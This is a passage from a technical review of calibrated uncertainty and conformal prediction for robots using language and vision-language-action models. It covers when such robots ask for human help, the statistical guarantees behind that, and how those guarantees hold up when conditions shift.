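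The 10% limit also allows a higher error rate among accepted translations. The system accepts only about a third of translations, so if it uses its full allowance, about 29% of those it accepts are wrong. Agreement between repeated samples did not reliably indicate a correct translation. Even when five translations of the same instruction all agreed, 37.5% were wrong, compared with 78% when they disagreed. Some errors came from the test itself, which had conflicting reference translations for 114 instructions.

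Improving the translator helped more than improving the threshold could have. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model, was trained specifically for a third logic that describes spatial relations and got only about 15% of those translations wrong. With the same 10% limit, the system accepted 88.9% of its translations.

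## Experiments with models that control motion directly

A vision-language-action model outputs numbers for the position, rotation and grip of the robot's hand, so there is no short list of options from which a threshold could remove the wrong ones.

Uncertainty about a movement is also hard to interpret. A robot can pick up a cup in several ways, and a model that divides its confidence among them looks uncertain even though any of them would work. Uncertainty can also come from choices that don't affect the outcome. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of demonstrators who open and close an empty gripper at random on the way to an object. A model trained on their demonstrations will be uncertain about what to do with the gripper at that stage, but this uncertainty is unrelated to its chance of success.

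Mistakes are harder to locate too. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) points out that they often build up gradually, as the hand drifts or a grasp goes out of alignment, so there may be no single wrong decision to catch. The decisions also come too fast for a person to check each one. The demonstrations used to train the robot in *INSIGHT* contain 30 recorded movements per second.

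### Turning motions back into options

One solution is to generate several complete motions and describe them in words, which restores the list of options. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) does this with a method called Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS). The robots run a diffusion policy, a network that generates a motion by gradually refining random numbers, so it can produce different motions for the same scene. UPS works in four steps.

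1. The policy generates ten candidate motions for the next phase of the task, such as a grasp or a placement.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts future camera images, predicts the outcome of each motion. The policy plans only a short stretch at a time, so the two networks take turns. The policy proposes a stretch, the world model predicts the resulting scene, and the policy continues from there.
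3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. The software merges outcomes that have the same meaning and adds "none of the above".
4. A vision-language model gives each option a probability, and a calibrated threshold determines which options remain.

If one motion remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and checks the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over with a hand controller, and the robot later learns from the correction. KnowNo has no such response when a robot understands an instruction but lacks the skill to carry it out.

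Step 4 is difficult because vision-language models are often too confident, especially when every motion is wrong. Suppose someone wants a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten motions end in the right-hand hole. If the model is prompted only for the best option, it strongly favours the right-hand hole, though the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list the person's possible intentions, with a probability for each, and then rate the options under each intention. If it gives left-handedness a 10% chance, "none of the above" can receive up to 10% from that possibility. The model writes these probabilities as text. Token probabilities, which KnowNo uses, worked less well because they often favoured certain options.

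Calibration works as in KnowNo, with one score for a whole task, but the prediction set must contain every valid option instead of at least one. The score therefore depends on the valid option with the lowest confidence. When two options are valid, they can't both have more than 50% confidence, and in nearly all ambiguous calibration cases the lower one had between 30% and 50%. Half of the 80 calibration cases were ambiguous, so with a target of 85% these cases determined the threshold. For a clear instruction on the real robot, the right option usually had more than 80%, which left all the others below the threshold.

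This rule makes the robot ask whenever two outcomes fit the instruction, even if the person doesn't care which one it picks. For example, the researchers counted "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable" as ambiguous, although the person has already said that any bin will do.

### Results with simulated and real arms

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a simulated arm that places a square nut on a peg, with the nut's handle facing left or right. They also tested it on a real arm that puts a cup in one of two bins or fits a table leg into one of two holes. The table shows how often the robot did what the person intended in the nut and cup tasks, with 20 trials for each figure. Forewarn is an earlier system in which a vision-language model picks a motion without calibration. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over at will, and the robot then learns from these corrections.

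| Method | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Nut, clear | Nut, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| HG-DAgger, after corrections | 50% | 55% | 60% | 45% |
| UPS, before corrections | 85% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| UPS, after corrections | 90% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

Most of the improvement on clear instructions came from choosing among ten motions, which Forewarn also does. Calibration made more difference when the instruction was ambiguous. In those cup trials, Forewarn carried out a wrong motion in 8 of 20 and UPS in 2 of 20. One trial changes a rate by five percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

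Learning from corrections raised the success rate but made the robot less likely to stop. Before the corrections, UPS completed 30 of the 40 cup trials, rightly stopped for help in 6, stopped needlessly in 1 and failed without asking in 3. Afterwards it never stopped for help, completing 34 trials and failing in the other 6.

The researchers measured people's effort as the share of steps under human control. In the cup task, this was 6% with UPS, 10% with HG-DAgger and 16% with EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when several copies of a policy disagree. In simulation, the shares were 5.8%, 20% and 27%, respectively. With the table leg, the share was 5% for UPS and 6% for HG-DAgger. These figures count a question as one step, which probably understates the effort of answering it. They also leave out the effort of watching the robot throughout, which HG-DAgger requires and UPS doesn't.

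The guarantee for UPS applies to the choice among described outcomes and assumes that both the world model's predictions and the descriptions are accurate. If the cup lands in the bin in the prediction but on its rim in reality, the robot can choose correctly and still fail. Yuan and colleagues think the world model's trouble with precise contact explains the weaker results in simulation and with the table leg. The instructions in the real cup and table-leg tests came from the same lists as the calibration instructions, so these tests don't show how the robot handles new wording.

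### How accurate the model's own confidence is

Imagining ten motions takes much more computation than reading probabilities that the model already produces. Zollo and Zemel compared their confidence score, the average token probability, with the outcomes of simulated trials in LIBERO, a benchmark in which an arm handles household objects. They took the score before the robot first moved. They tested four models on four groups of tasks, plus compressed versions of one model, with 500 trials in each of the 22 settings. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. These are some of the results:

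| Model and tasks | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, object tasks | 93.6% | 0.046 |
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 82.8% | 0.088 |
| UniVLA, spatial tasks | 97.2% | 0.162 |
| NORA, object tasks | 96.0% | 0.210 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53.2% | 0.381 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error tended to be smaller on tasks the model did better on. UniVLA and NORA didn't clearly show this pattern. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the spatial trials, so it had almost no room to be overconfident, yet its confidence was off by 16 percentage points on average. Its confidence must usually have been too low, and a robot relying on it would have asked for help needlessly.

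Zollo and Zemel found that part of the calibration error comes from the wording of the instruction. They had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction (such as "lift the black bowl" and "grasp the black bowl") and averaged the confidence across them, while the robot still followed the original instruction. For OpenVLA, averaging reduced the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053 on spatial tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on a group of tasks with varied goals. For the other three models, tested on spatial tasks, averaging changed the error by less than 0.01.

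Different parts of a movement also need different corrections. An OpenVLA movement has seven dimensions, including the grip, and the calibration error of some dimensions was up to twice that of others. The researchers fitted a separate Platt curve to each dimension before averaging. This consistently worked better than fitting one curve to the average, and in some cases it reduced the error by almost 20%. The method requires each token to belong to a single dimension, which isn't the case in UniVLA or NORA.

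Waiting can also make a robot's confidence estimates more reliable. In tests with OpenVLA, the calibration error fell sharply during the first half of a task and then levelled off or rose again. In one trial, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence dropped between 20% and 40% of the way through, before it touched the bottle, and it later knocked the bottle over. A robot could continue while it is well away from any object and check its confidence just before contact. Zollo and Zemel offer this only as an illustration, and the same rule would have interrupted a grasp in a different trial, which succeeded.

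### Training on outcomes

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested how well confidence scores separate failures from successes on LIBERO's long tasks and in recordings from two real robot arms. On tasks left out of the predictors' training data, the model's token probabilities and simple summaries of them scored between 0.40 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same probabilities became more useful when the researchers trained a small network to interpret them. The training data were past attempts with a label for success or failure. If f_t is the network's prediction at step t, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the training loss for an attempt with T steps is

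(f_1 − f_2)² + (f_2 − f_3)² + … + (f_{T−1} − f_T)² + (f_T − y)².

The last prediction should match the outcome, and each earlier one should match the prediction one step later. If attempts usually succeed once the robot has a firm grip on the bottle, the network learns to give a high probability at that point, which raises its predictions for the steps that lead there. Reinforcement learning uses this technique, called temporal-difference learning, to estimate future rewards. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that predicting success and estimating future reward are the same problem, because the expected future reward is also the prediction of success with the smallest squared error.

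The network scored 0.727 for OpenVLA on new LIBERO tasks when action probabilities were its only input. On the two real arms, it scored 0.730 with the WidowX but only 0.574 with the Franka. Its predictions for the Franka had a mean squared error of 0.228, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would have had, since half of the recorded attempts on that arm had succeeded. A version that used the model's internal features scored 0.684 on the Franka. On the WidowX, an existing detector called SAFE outperformed the new training method, with a score of 0.832.

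### Help triggers from uncertainty about each token

Karli and colleagues trained a classifier to flag the individual steps at which a robot needs help, which can't be identified from a low chance of success alone. In each step, the robot takes in its camera images, outputs a short sequence of movements and carries it out. The model that controls the robot, π0-FAST, represents each sequence as a varying number of tokens.

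For each token, the software records how widely the model's probability is spread (the entropy), how improbable the chosen token was, and two estimates meant to separate ambiguity in the situation from gaps in the model's knowledge. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes these four numbers for each token, in order, and outputs the probability that the robot needs help.

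The training data came from 160 attempts at four toy-kitchen tasks, such as putting corn in a pot. The researchers marked every step at which the robot's movement did not advance the task. They also trained a second classifier with labels only for whether each attempt had succeeded. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set a threshold on a step's overall entropy, aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

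| Method | Needed help that it requested | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled steps | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| Classifier trained on outcomes | 18.5% | 85.3% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 81.8% | 32.3% |

The conformal threshold met its target, since it missed only 18.2% of the steps that needed help. However, the reported averages imply that about 27% of steps needed help and that the robot asked for it at about 69% of all steps. Of these requests, 32.3% were needed, only slightly more than the 27% or so expected if the robot had asked at random. With the classifier trained on labelled steps, the robot asked at about 27% of steps and was usually right.

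The threshold performed poorly because it needs one number per step, and that number can hide a short burst of uncertainty among many confident tokens. The transformer can instead learn which patterns come before trouble. A designer could also calibrate the classifier's output with conformal prediction, which would probably give the same limit on missed requests with far fewer interruptions.

The comparison changed when the researchers moved the objects and added new ones. The classifier trained on labelled steps then requested only 43% of the needed help, compared with 75% for the conformal threshold. The guarantee no longer applied, and the threshold's 25% miss rate exceeded the 20% limit. Its frequent requests kept it from missing more.

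Labelling every step is slow and partly subjective, while recording whether an attempt succeeded is easy. In a test of timing, the classifier trained on outcomes made 0.12 help requests per successful attempt, compared with 0.71 for the classifier trained on labelled steps. But in failed attempts its first request came later, at step 7.9 on average compared with step 5.6. The better choice depends on whether late warnings or unnecessary interruptions cause more harm.

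### Calibrating on danger itself

The kind of example used for calibration determines which error the guarantee limits. Karli and colleagues calibrated the entropy threshold on steps that needed help, which limits missed requests for help. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used conformal prediction, to stop attempts that were likely to fail, but they calibrated on successful attempts. This guarantees that at least a chosen share of successful attempts will finish without a false alarm, but it doesn't limit missed failures, since a detector that never stopped the robot would also meet the guarantee.

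A designer who worries mainly about accidents can instead calibrate on dangerous moments. A person watches the robot work and presses a stop button when a motion looks dangerous, at most once per run. The software can represent the situation at each press by the robot's position or by the model's internal features. The designer keeps some of these situations as reference points and measures the distance from each remaining situation to its nearest reference point.

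Suppose there are 19 of these distances and the tolerated miss rate is 10%. The 18th smallest distance becomes the radius of a warning region around every reference point, and the robot stops or asks for help when it enters the region. The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction applies again, so if new runs are exchangeable with the earlier ones, the region will contain at least 90% of the situations in which the person would press the button.

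Using only the hazards in the calculation removes a weakness of KnowNo's guarantee, which allows all the tolerated failures to occur on hazardous tasks. Nine button presses, in addition to the reference points, would be enough for a 10% limit. Collecting them may still take a long time. If one run in 20 is dangerous, nine presses require about 180 runs.

Nothing limits false alarms, so the warning region may be large enough to stop the robot constantly. The region also depends on the judgement of the person who pressed the button, so the 90% doesn't include dangers that this person would overlook. Once the robot starts to avoid the region, its runs no longer resemble those used for calibration.

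### Certifying a threshold by counting failed tasks

A designer can also calibrate on failed tasks, as Liu and colleagues do in R2-VLA. Their method lets models that learn from examples while they work ask for help. Before each decision, the motion model looks up four similar moments in a memory of expert demonstrations. These examples don't always help. In one trial, the model was supposed to put a bowl on a cabinet. It retrieved demonstrations of the right task but still moved the bowl away from the cabinet.

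A small additional network predicts how far the model's next movements will be from those the expert would make. If the predicted distance is above a threshold, the robot asks for help and the expert chooses the movements. The distance is a root-mean-square difference, with each dimension divided by its usual variation so that rotations and changes of position are comparable.

The researchers trained this network partly on misleading examples, such as moments from a different task in the same scene. With π0-FAST as the motion model, training on these examples reduced requests from 61.7% to 49.0% of decision points and raised success slightly.

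A movement can differ from the expert's and work equally well, so the robot may ask needless questions when the predicted distance is large. But Liu and colleagues prove that if the predicted distances are accurate and the robot acts alone only when its movements are close to the expert's, its failure rate can't be much higher than the expert's. The proof assumes that similar movements have similar effects, which may not hold when a few millimetres determine whether a grasp succeeds.

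The guarantee on the success rate comes from Learn-then-Test, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. The robot attempts 200 calibration tasks with each of ten candidate thresholds. The researchers accept a 5% chance of approving at least one bad threshold, which allows 0.5% for each.

Suppose the failure limit is 20%. A threshold with a true failure rate of exactly 20% would produce about 40 failures in 200 tasks. The probability that it produces 25 or fewer is 0.36%, which is low enough for a threshold with 25 failures to pass, but the probability of 26 or fewer is 0.64%, which is too high. To certify a success rate of 80%, the robot has to succeed in at least 87.5% of the calibration tasks.

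With little data, even a perfect record may not be enough to show that a threshold meets the failure limit. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 10% limit and no failures in 50 tasks. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of no failures would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.52%, just above the 0.5% allowed when there are ten thresholds.

### Results with a simulated expert

Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA with three motion models on four groups of LIBERO tasks. The table gives averages over the four groups. The last column shows the results when the robot received the same amount of help at random moments.

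| Motion model | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Decision points with help | Success with random help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% | 54.9% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% | 60.3% |

For π0-FAST, help at random moments raised success by 2.7 percentage points, and using the predicted distance to choose the moments added another 6.5. Using the entropy of the model's actions instead worked less well, with 70.2% success and help at 59.1% of decision points.

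The robot reached its target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group. The exception was π0-FAST on object tasks, where the success rate was 78.9% and the target was 80%. The researchers suggest that the number of test runs may explain the shortfall.

However, these results are hard to reconcile with the calibration test. With a target of 80%, π0-FAST succeeded in 83.2% of spatial tasks. If that was its true success rate, it would have had only about a 6% chance of passing with a given threshold, because the test allowed at most 25 failures. The researchers also report 84.0% success on these tasks after calibration with only 50 tasks. That version of the test allows at most two failures, and a robot with a true success rate of 84% would pass less than 1% of the time. The calibration tasks may have been easier than the evaluation tasks, or the procedure may have been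 less strict than the paper describes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the benefit of well-timed help than for the guarantee.

The "expert" in these tests was another motion policy in the simulation, trained on all the demonstrations, including those the researchers had reserved for testing the robot. It could take over for a moment at a time, as often as necessary. A person could hardly do this at half of a robot's decision points, and would probably have to take over for longer stretches or steer the whole task. The help rates in the table therefore can't be compared with KnowNo's, where each request is a question that someone can answer in words.

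On the long tasks, the robot running π0-FAST still failed in 57.3% of trials, even though the expert chose the movements at 66.3% of decision points. The paper doesn't give the expert's own success rate, so it's unclear whether the expert often failed at these tasks too or whether a few bad movements by the robot were enough to ruin an attempt.

### Recalibrating after each change of memory

R2-VLA can also learn from the help it receives by adding the expert's corrections to its memory of demonstrations. Over several rounds with π0-FAST, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less. But the additions invalidate the old threshold, because the model may now retrieve different examples in the same situation. This changes both its movement and the predicted distance from the expert's movement, even though the networks are unchanged.

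Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the calibration with fresh tasks after every change of memory. They also divide the 5% error allowance among the rounds so that the guarantee holds for all of them at once. With five rounds, each threshold gets an allowance of only 0.1%, so under a 20% failure limit it passes with at most 22 failures in 200 tasks instead of 25.

Each round also requires many runs. One different movement can change everything that follows, so a higher threshold doesn't always lead to fewer requests. The robot therefore has to attempt the calibration tasks separately with every threshold. Ten thresholds and 200 tasks make 2,000 attempts. This is feasible in simulation, but a physical robot that needs a minute per attempt would take about 33 hours per round, with an expert available throughout. Using fewer calibration tasks saves time but leads to more requests. With 50 tasks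 instead of 200, π0-FAST asked for help at 55.1% of decision points instead of 49.0%.

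## Tests of the guarantee when conditions change

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A robot can easily violate this condition by moving to another kitchen, serving another person or running on a newer language model. The old threshold still produces prediction sets that look normal, so the software's output doesn't show that coverage has dropped.

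### Five kinds of change

In a new home, a robot encounters different scenes and objects. KnowNo's calibration and test tasks came from the same lists of objects, but a household may own something that no calibration task included, such as an air fryer. The model may be less accurate about that object, or just as accurate but less confident.

The mix of instructions can also change while each type stays the same. In the earlier example, coverage was 95% for clear instructions and 70% for ambiguous ones, and overall coverage was 90% because 80% of the instructions were clear. If a new owner speaks more loosely and half of the instructions are ambiguous, overall coverage falls to 82.5%, even though the robot handles each type as well as before.

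A new user may mean something different by the same words in the same scene. If one person's "usual mug" is blue and the next person's is white, the model receives the same inputs and gives the same confidences, but the right answer has changed. Only labels or answers from the new person can reveal this.

When a provider updates the language model, the old threshold is still calibrated for the previous version. The designer can rerun the stored calibration tasks on the new model to compute a new threshold. In KnowNo, however, the model writes the candidate steps itself, so someone also has to label the new candidates.

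Finally, the robot's own behaviour affects what it sees. KnowNo's proof handles this within a task by treating the whole task as one case, but changes to the robot between tasks are a separate problem. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) calibrate a warning system on the moments when a person stopped a robot. Their guarantee applies only to the control policy that produced those moments, so it lapses if the designer changes the policy to avoid such stops. They also advise sampling starting positions that match the expected conditions of use.

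### How much coverage a shift can cost

The size of a distribution shift can be measured by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 5% of requests in a new home involve the air fryer and the rest follow the old distribution, the distance is 0.05.

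Barber, Candès and colleagues derived a limit on the lost coverage in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2023). Their argument swaps the new case with one calibration case at a time and asks how much the swap changes the distribution of the whole collection. Under exchangeability it changes nothing. Otherwise the swap disturbs two places in the collection. If the cases are independent and each calibration case is at distance d from the new one, the swapped and unswapped collections can agree in both places with probability (1 − d)², so they are at most 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d² apart. Averaging over the N possible swaps gives

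miss rate ≤ ε + N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²).

With an error level of 10%, 400 calibration cases and a distance of 0.05, the limit is 0.10 + (400/401) × 0.0975, or about 19.7%. A small shift can nearly double the permitted error. More calibration data doesn't lower this limit, which approaches 19.75% as the number of cases grows.

This limit is higher than necessary when all calibration cases are independent draws from one population, because the theorem also covers calibration cases collected under varying conditions. When only the new case comes from a different distribution, changing its distribution by 0.05 can raise the probability of a miss by at most 0.05, so the limit is 15%. The air fryer example comes close to 15%, since a robot that misses 10% of the familiar requests and every request about the air fryer has a miss rate of 14.5%.

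Both figures are worst cases, and a shift may reduce coverage by much less. In the example with more ambiguous instructions, the mix of instructions changes by 0.3, so the simpler limit allows coverage to fall by up to 30 percentage points, but it falls by only 7.5 points.

For tasks with several steps, the distance has to be measured over whole tasks. If each step independently has a 5% chance of involving something new, about 40% of ten-step tasks contain at least one such step, and the distance between old and new tasks rises from 0.05 to 0.40.

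### Why the distance is rarely known

Conformal prediction uses only the scores, so coverage depends on how much the distribution of scores changes, which can be far less than the scenes themselves change. Repainting a kitchen changes every camera image, but coverage stays the same if the model's confidence in the right option does not change.

Computing those scores requires the right answers in the new conditions, which the designer usually lacks. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, state that the size of a shift can't be known without prior knowledge, and they estimate it from test data. A small sample gives a poor estimate. With 100 labelled tasks from a new home, an observed miss rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the true rate could well be 15%. Several hundred tasks would give a useful estimate, but the designer could then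 compute a new threshold from them and would no longer need to know the size of the shift.

### Language planners with new tasks

Liang and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 mixed tasks with a target of 85%, then tested it on three shifted collections. One had only clear instructions, another had only ambiguous instructions, and the third had new scenes and instructions. Only KnowNo's results test the guarantee, because Liang and colleagues ran their own method without a conformal threshold in these tests. The table shows the share of tasks in which the prediction set contained the right option and the share in which the robot asked for help.

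| Test tasks | GPT-3.5: success / asked | GPT-4 Turbo: success / asked |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in calibration (200) | 83.0% / 74.5% | 83.0% / 72.0% |
| Only clear instructions (200) | 90.5% / 67.0% | 95.0% / 36.5% |
| Only ambiguous instructions (200) | 84.5% / 86.5% | 93.5% / 85.5% |
| New scenes and instructions (100) | 80.0% / 86.0% | 85.0% / 61.0% |

The largest shortfall is with GPT-3.5 on the new scenes, where the success rate is 80%. Even with a true rate of 85%, a test of 100 tasks would give 80 successes or fewer about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that coverage fell. GPT-3.5 got its high success rate on clear instructions by asking for help on about two-thirds of them, though none required it.

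The GPT-4 Turbo results reflect more than a change in the mix of clear and ambiguous cases. A mixture of the clear and ambiguous collections should have a success rate between 93.5% and 95.0%, but the mixed collection reached only 83.0%. The clear and ambiguous collections must have been easier in some other way, or the thresholds must have differed. The appendix also lists the same nine figures for one uncalibrated method under both language models, which suggests a copying error.

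The success rate of Liang and colleagues' direct prediction fell from 99.5% on the mixed collection to 92.0% on the new scenes with GPT-4 Turbo, and from 92.0% to 88.0% with GPT-3.5. Direct prediction still did better than KnowNo on the new scenes, so a conformal threshold offered no visible protection against the shift in this experiment.

Wang and colleagues tested their retrained planner, CoFineLLM, outside its original grid world, on a 3-by-5 grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. They kept the threshold from the old grid, with a target of 95%. Across 80 new missions, such as putting the fire hydrant next to the red car, CoFineLLM was correct in 98.1% and the comparison model with ordinary training in 95.1%.

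Coverage stayed above the target on the new grid, but both models had started well above it. On the old grid, each was correct in 98.7% of missions, 3.7 percentage points above the target. The comparison model lost 3.6 of those points on the new grid, so a threshold that had only just met the target on the old grid would probably have missed it on the new one.

The shift was also mild, since the six actions and four types of mission stayed the same and the new grid was smaller. CoFineLLM asked for help at 6% of steps on the new grid, down from 9.7%, and completed 71.7% of missions without a question, up from 49.8%. The new missions may have been easier. As a demonstration, a small robot with an arm carried out some of the plans in a model town.

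To test how well a decision rule transfers between settings, Derner fitted CATWAY on household instructions, then applied it unchanged to a production cell, a mobile robot and TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark from other researchers. Ambiguity takes a different form in each setting. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a production cell that stocks three types of bolt.

CATWAY significantly outperformed the three prompted methods in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 in the two new robot settings and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly worse. The advantage was therefore less consistent outside the household data, though smaller test sets could produce the same pattern. These comparisons measure the average loss from wrong decisions on written instructions, so they don't test coverage.

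The source of the probabilities affected how well the rule transferred. For the two model versions in which unanimous votes always led to a question, a rule based only on votes had an average loss of 0.49 on TRUST-NAV. CATWAY, which also uses the model's ratings, had losses of 0.13 and 0.09. Derner cites earlier work in which corrections such as Platt scaling, fitted in one setting, made calibration worse in about a third of cases when applied to another. Fitted probabilities can therefore become unreliable in a new setting, as conformal thresholds can.

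### New buildings

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) reports a larger test of changed surroundings, in which simulated robots navigate scans of real buildings by following instructions such as "enter the second door". At each step, the robot chooses a neighbouring viewpoint to move to or stops. Calibration used buildings on which the navigation models had trained, while the tests used buildings new to the models.

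Episode-normalised conformal prediction gives each route one score, taken from its worst step, much as KnowNo uses the lowest confidence in a task. It also adjusts the threshold at each step according to the model's confidence. If p_max is the model's highest confidence at a step and q is the calibrated threshold, an option stays in the set when its score is at most q × (2 − p_max). If q is 0.40 and the score is one minus the confidence, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.56 to stay when p_max is 0.9, but only 0.36 when p_max is 0.4. The set therefore tends to grow when the model's highest confidence is low.

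When calibration and test routes came from the same pool of buildings, the share of routes with the right option in every set was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average over 300 random divisions of the data. In new buildings, this share fell below the target in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the guarantee on whole routes no longer held.

Feliren and colleagues instead emphasise that coverage averaged over steps stayed above the target for every model, score and error level. With a 90% target, it ranged from 93.6% to 99.0%. Step coverage is a weaker standard than covering whole routes. If every route had six steps and one route in five had a single miss, only 80% of routes would be fully covered, but 96.7% of steps would be. A method calibrated to cover whole routes therefore starts with step coverage above the target, and here it stayed above the target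 despite the shift because of that margin.

The ordinary method, which treats every step as a separate case, missed the 90% target in five of the six combinations, covering between 83.0% and 89.2% of steps. The article says that it fell short in all six, but the table shows coverage above the target for the model HAMT on the dataset REVERIE.

With a 70% coverage target, the prediction sets for two models on the R2R dataset contained only the model's first choice at every step. That can happen only if the first choice was right in at least 70% of the calibration steps. In new buildings it was right in only about 62% of steps, so coverage fell below the target, to about 62%, and the robot would never have asked for help. Part of this drop probably comes from calibrating on buildings the model had seen in training, where it was unusually accurate. A designer can avoid that part of the drop by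 calibrating on buildings held out of training.

In new buildings, sets had to be large to include the right action at most steps. With a 90% target, the average set had between 3.6 and 8.8 options, so a robot that asked for help whenever its set had several options would ask very often. Feliren and colleagues therefore tried having one model, DUET, act on its first choice and ask only when the set exceeded a size limit. The simulator supplied the right action whenever the robot asked.

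| When the robot asks | Rate of asking | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 options | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 options | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 option | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Set size was evidently a useful sign of trouble even where the guarantee had failed. However, the researchers chose these limits on set size after seeing the test buildings, and with other models the same limit makes the robot ask for help at different rates. KnowNo's argument that the robot will succeed also no longer holds when the limit is above one, because a robot that picks its first choice from several options can leave the route the calibration depends on.

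### What an average conceals after a shift

Overall coverage can fall only modestly even when coverage fails completely on some kinds of case. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured this for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three vision-language models that classify images by matching them to written labels. They calibrated on about 25,000 photographs in 1,000 classes for a coverage target of 90%, then tested on drawings of the same things, about 50 per class.

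Overall coverage on the drawings was about 86% for all three models, but 10–12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had none. With 50 drawings per class and true coverage of 90%, almost no class would fall below 70% by chance.

These results use a score that adds up the model's confidence in every class ranked at least as high as the right one. With KnowNo's score, which is one minus the model's confidence in the right class, overall coverage was lower, at 77–84%. Coverage was only 29–45% on photographs selected because they fool classifiers.

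The calibration photographs gave almost no indication of which classes would fail. For CLIP, a class's coverage on drawings correlated at 0.70 with the model's accuracy on drawings of that class, but at only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. Overall coverage looked acceptable because the prediction set contained the right class 97–99% of the time when the model's first guess was right, which offset coverage of 65–75% when the guess was wrong.

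Common remedies didn't bring the worst classes up to the target coverage. Separate thresholds for each class raised the lowest coverage on photographs from about 20% to over 50%, but barely changed the share of badly covered classes on drawings. Raising CLIP's overall target to 99.9% brought its worst class to only 31%, even though the prediction sets held an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels. New thresholds computed from labelled drawings of every class raised the worst coverage to about 75%, still below the target.

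No robot took part in this study, and a household planner usually chooses among five options rather than 1,000. The mechanism could still affect a robot that recognises objects with such models. If one type of metal bowl looks unlike anything in the calibration scenes, the robot could misjudge it every time, and the overall success rate would hardly change.

### Weighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of cases changes, the designer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Suppose 320 of 400 calibration tasks are clear and 80 are ambiguous, but half of the tasks in the new home are ambiguous. Each clear task gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each ambiguous one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the two types have equal total weight. The threshold is then the score that covers 90% of the total weight. It might cover 98% of the clear tasks and 82% of the ambiguous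 ones.

The designer has to know the new mix. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, estimate it with a classifier that predicts the type of each new case. If λ_k is the estimated share of type k, n_k is the number of calibration cases of that type, and m_k(q) is the number of those with scores of at most q, the threshold is the smallest q for which

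Σ λ_k × m_k(q)/(n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

Coverage provably holds if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. A second version averages the predictions over a batch of new cases and requires only the average to be right, which is easier to achieve. Neither version requires labels from the new conditions, so a robot could estimate the mix from a few weeks of instructions without anyone stating what each one meant.

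The method assumes that each type of case stays the same. It can't detect that a new owner means something else by the same words, and it can't adjust for an air fryer if no calibration task includes one. Weighting also makes the threshold less precise. In the example above, 80 tasks carry half of the weight, so the threshold is about as precise as one from 256 equally weighted tasks.

When the designer doesn't know the types, Wang and colleagues weight calibration cases by how closely the model's internal representation of each one matches that of the new case. They offer no proof for this version. They found that similar representations don't always indicate the same type, so they keep only the most similar part of the calibration data.

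If the designer has enough data to set a separate threshold for each type of task, weighting is unnecessary. When coverage reaches 90% on both clear and ambiguous tasks, it reaches 90% on any mixture of them. This also assumes that the types themselves stay the same.

### Widening the threshold for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction allows for any shift up to a chosen size. If the shift has a total variation distance of at most 0.05 and the designer wants a miss rate of at most 10%, calibrating at 5% is enough, because the shift can add at most 5 percentage points. This makes the prediction sets larger, so the robot asks more questions even if no shift occurs.

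Another approach limits how far each score can move. If the model's confidence in the right option falls by at most 0.05 in a new kitchen, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 preserves coverage. This assumption suits a model that becomes slightly less sure of everything, while the total variation bound is better for a home where most tasks are familiar and a few are completely new.

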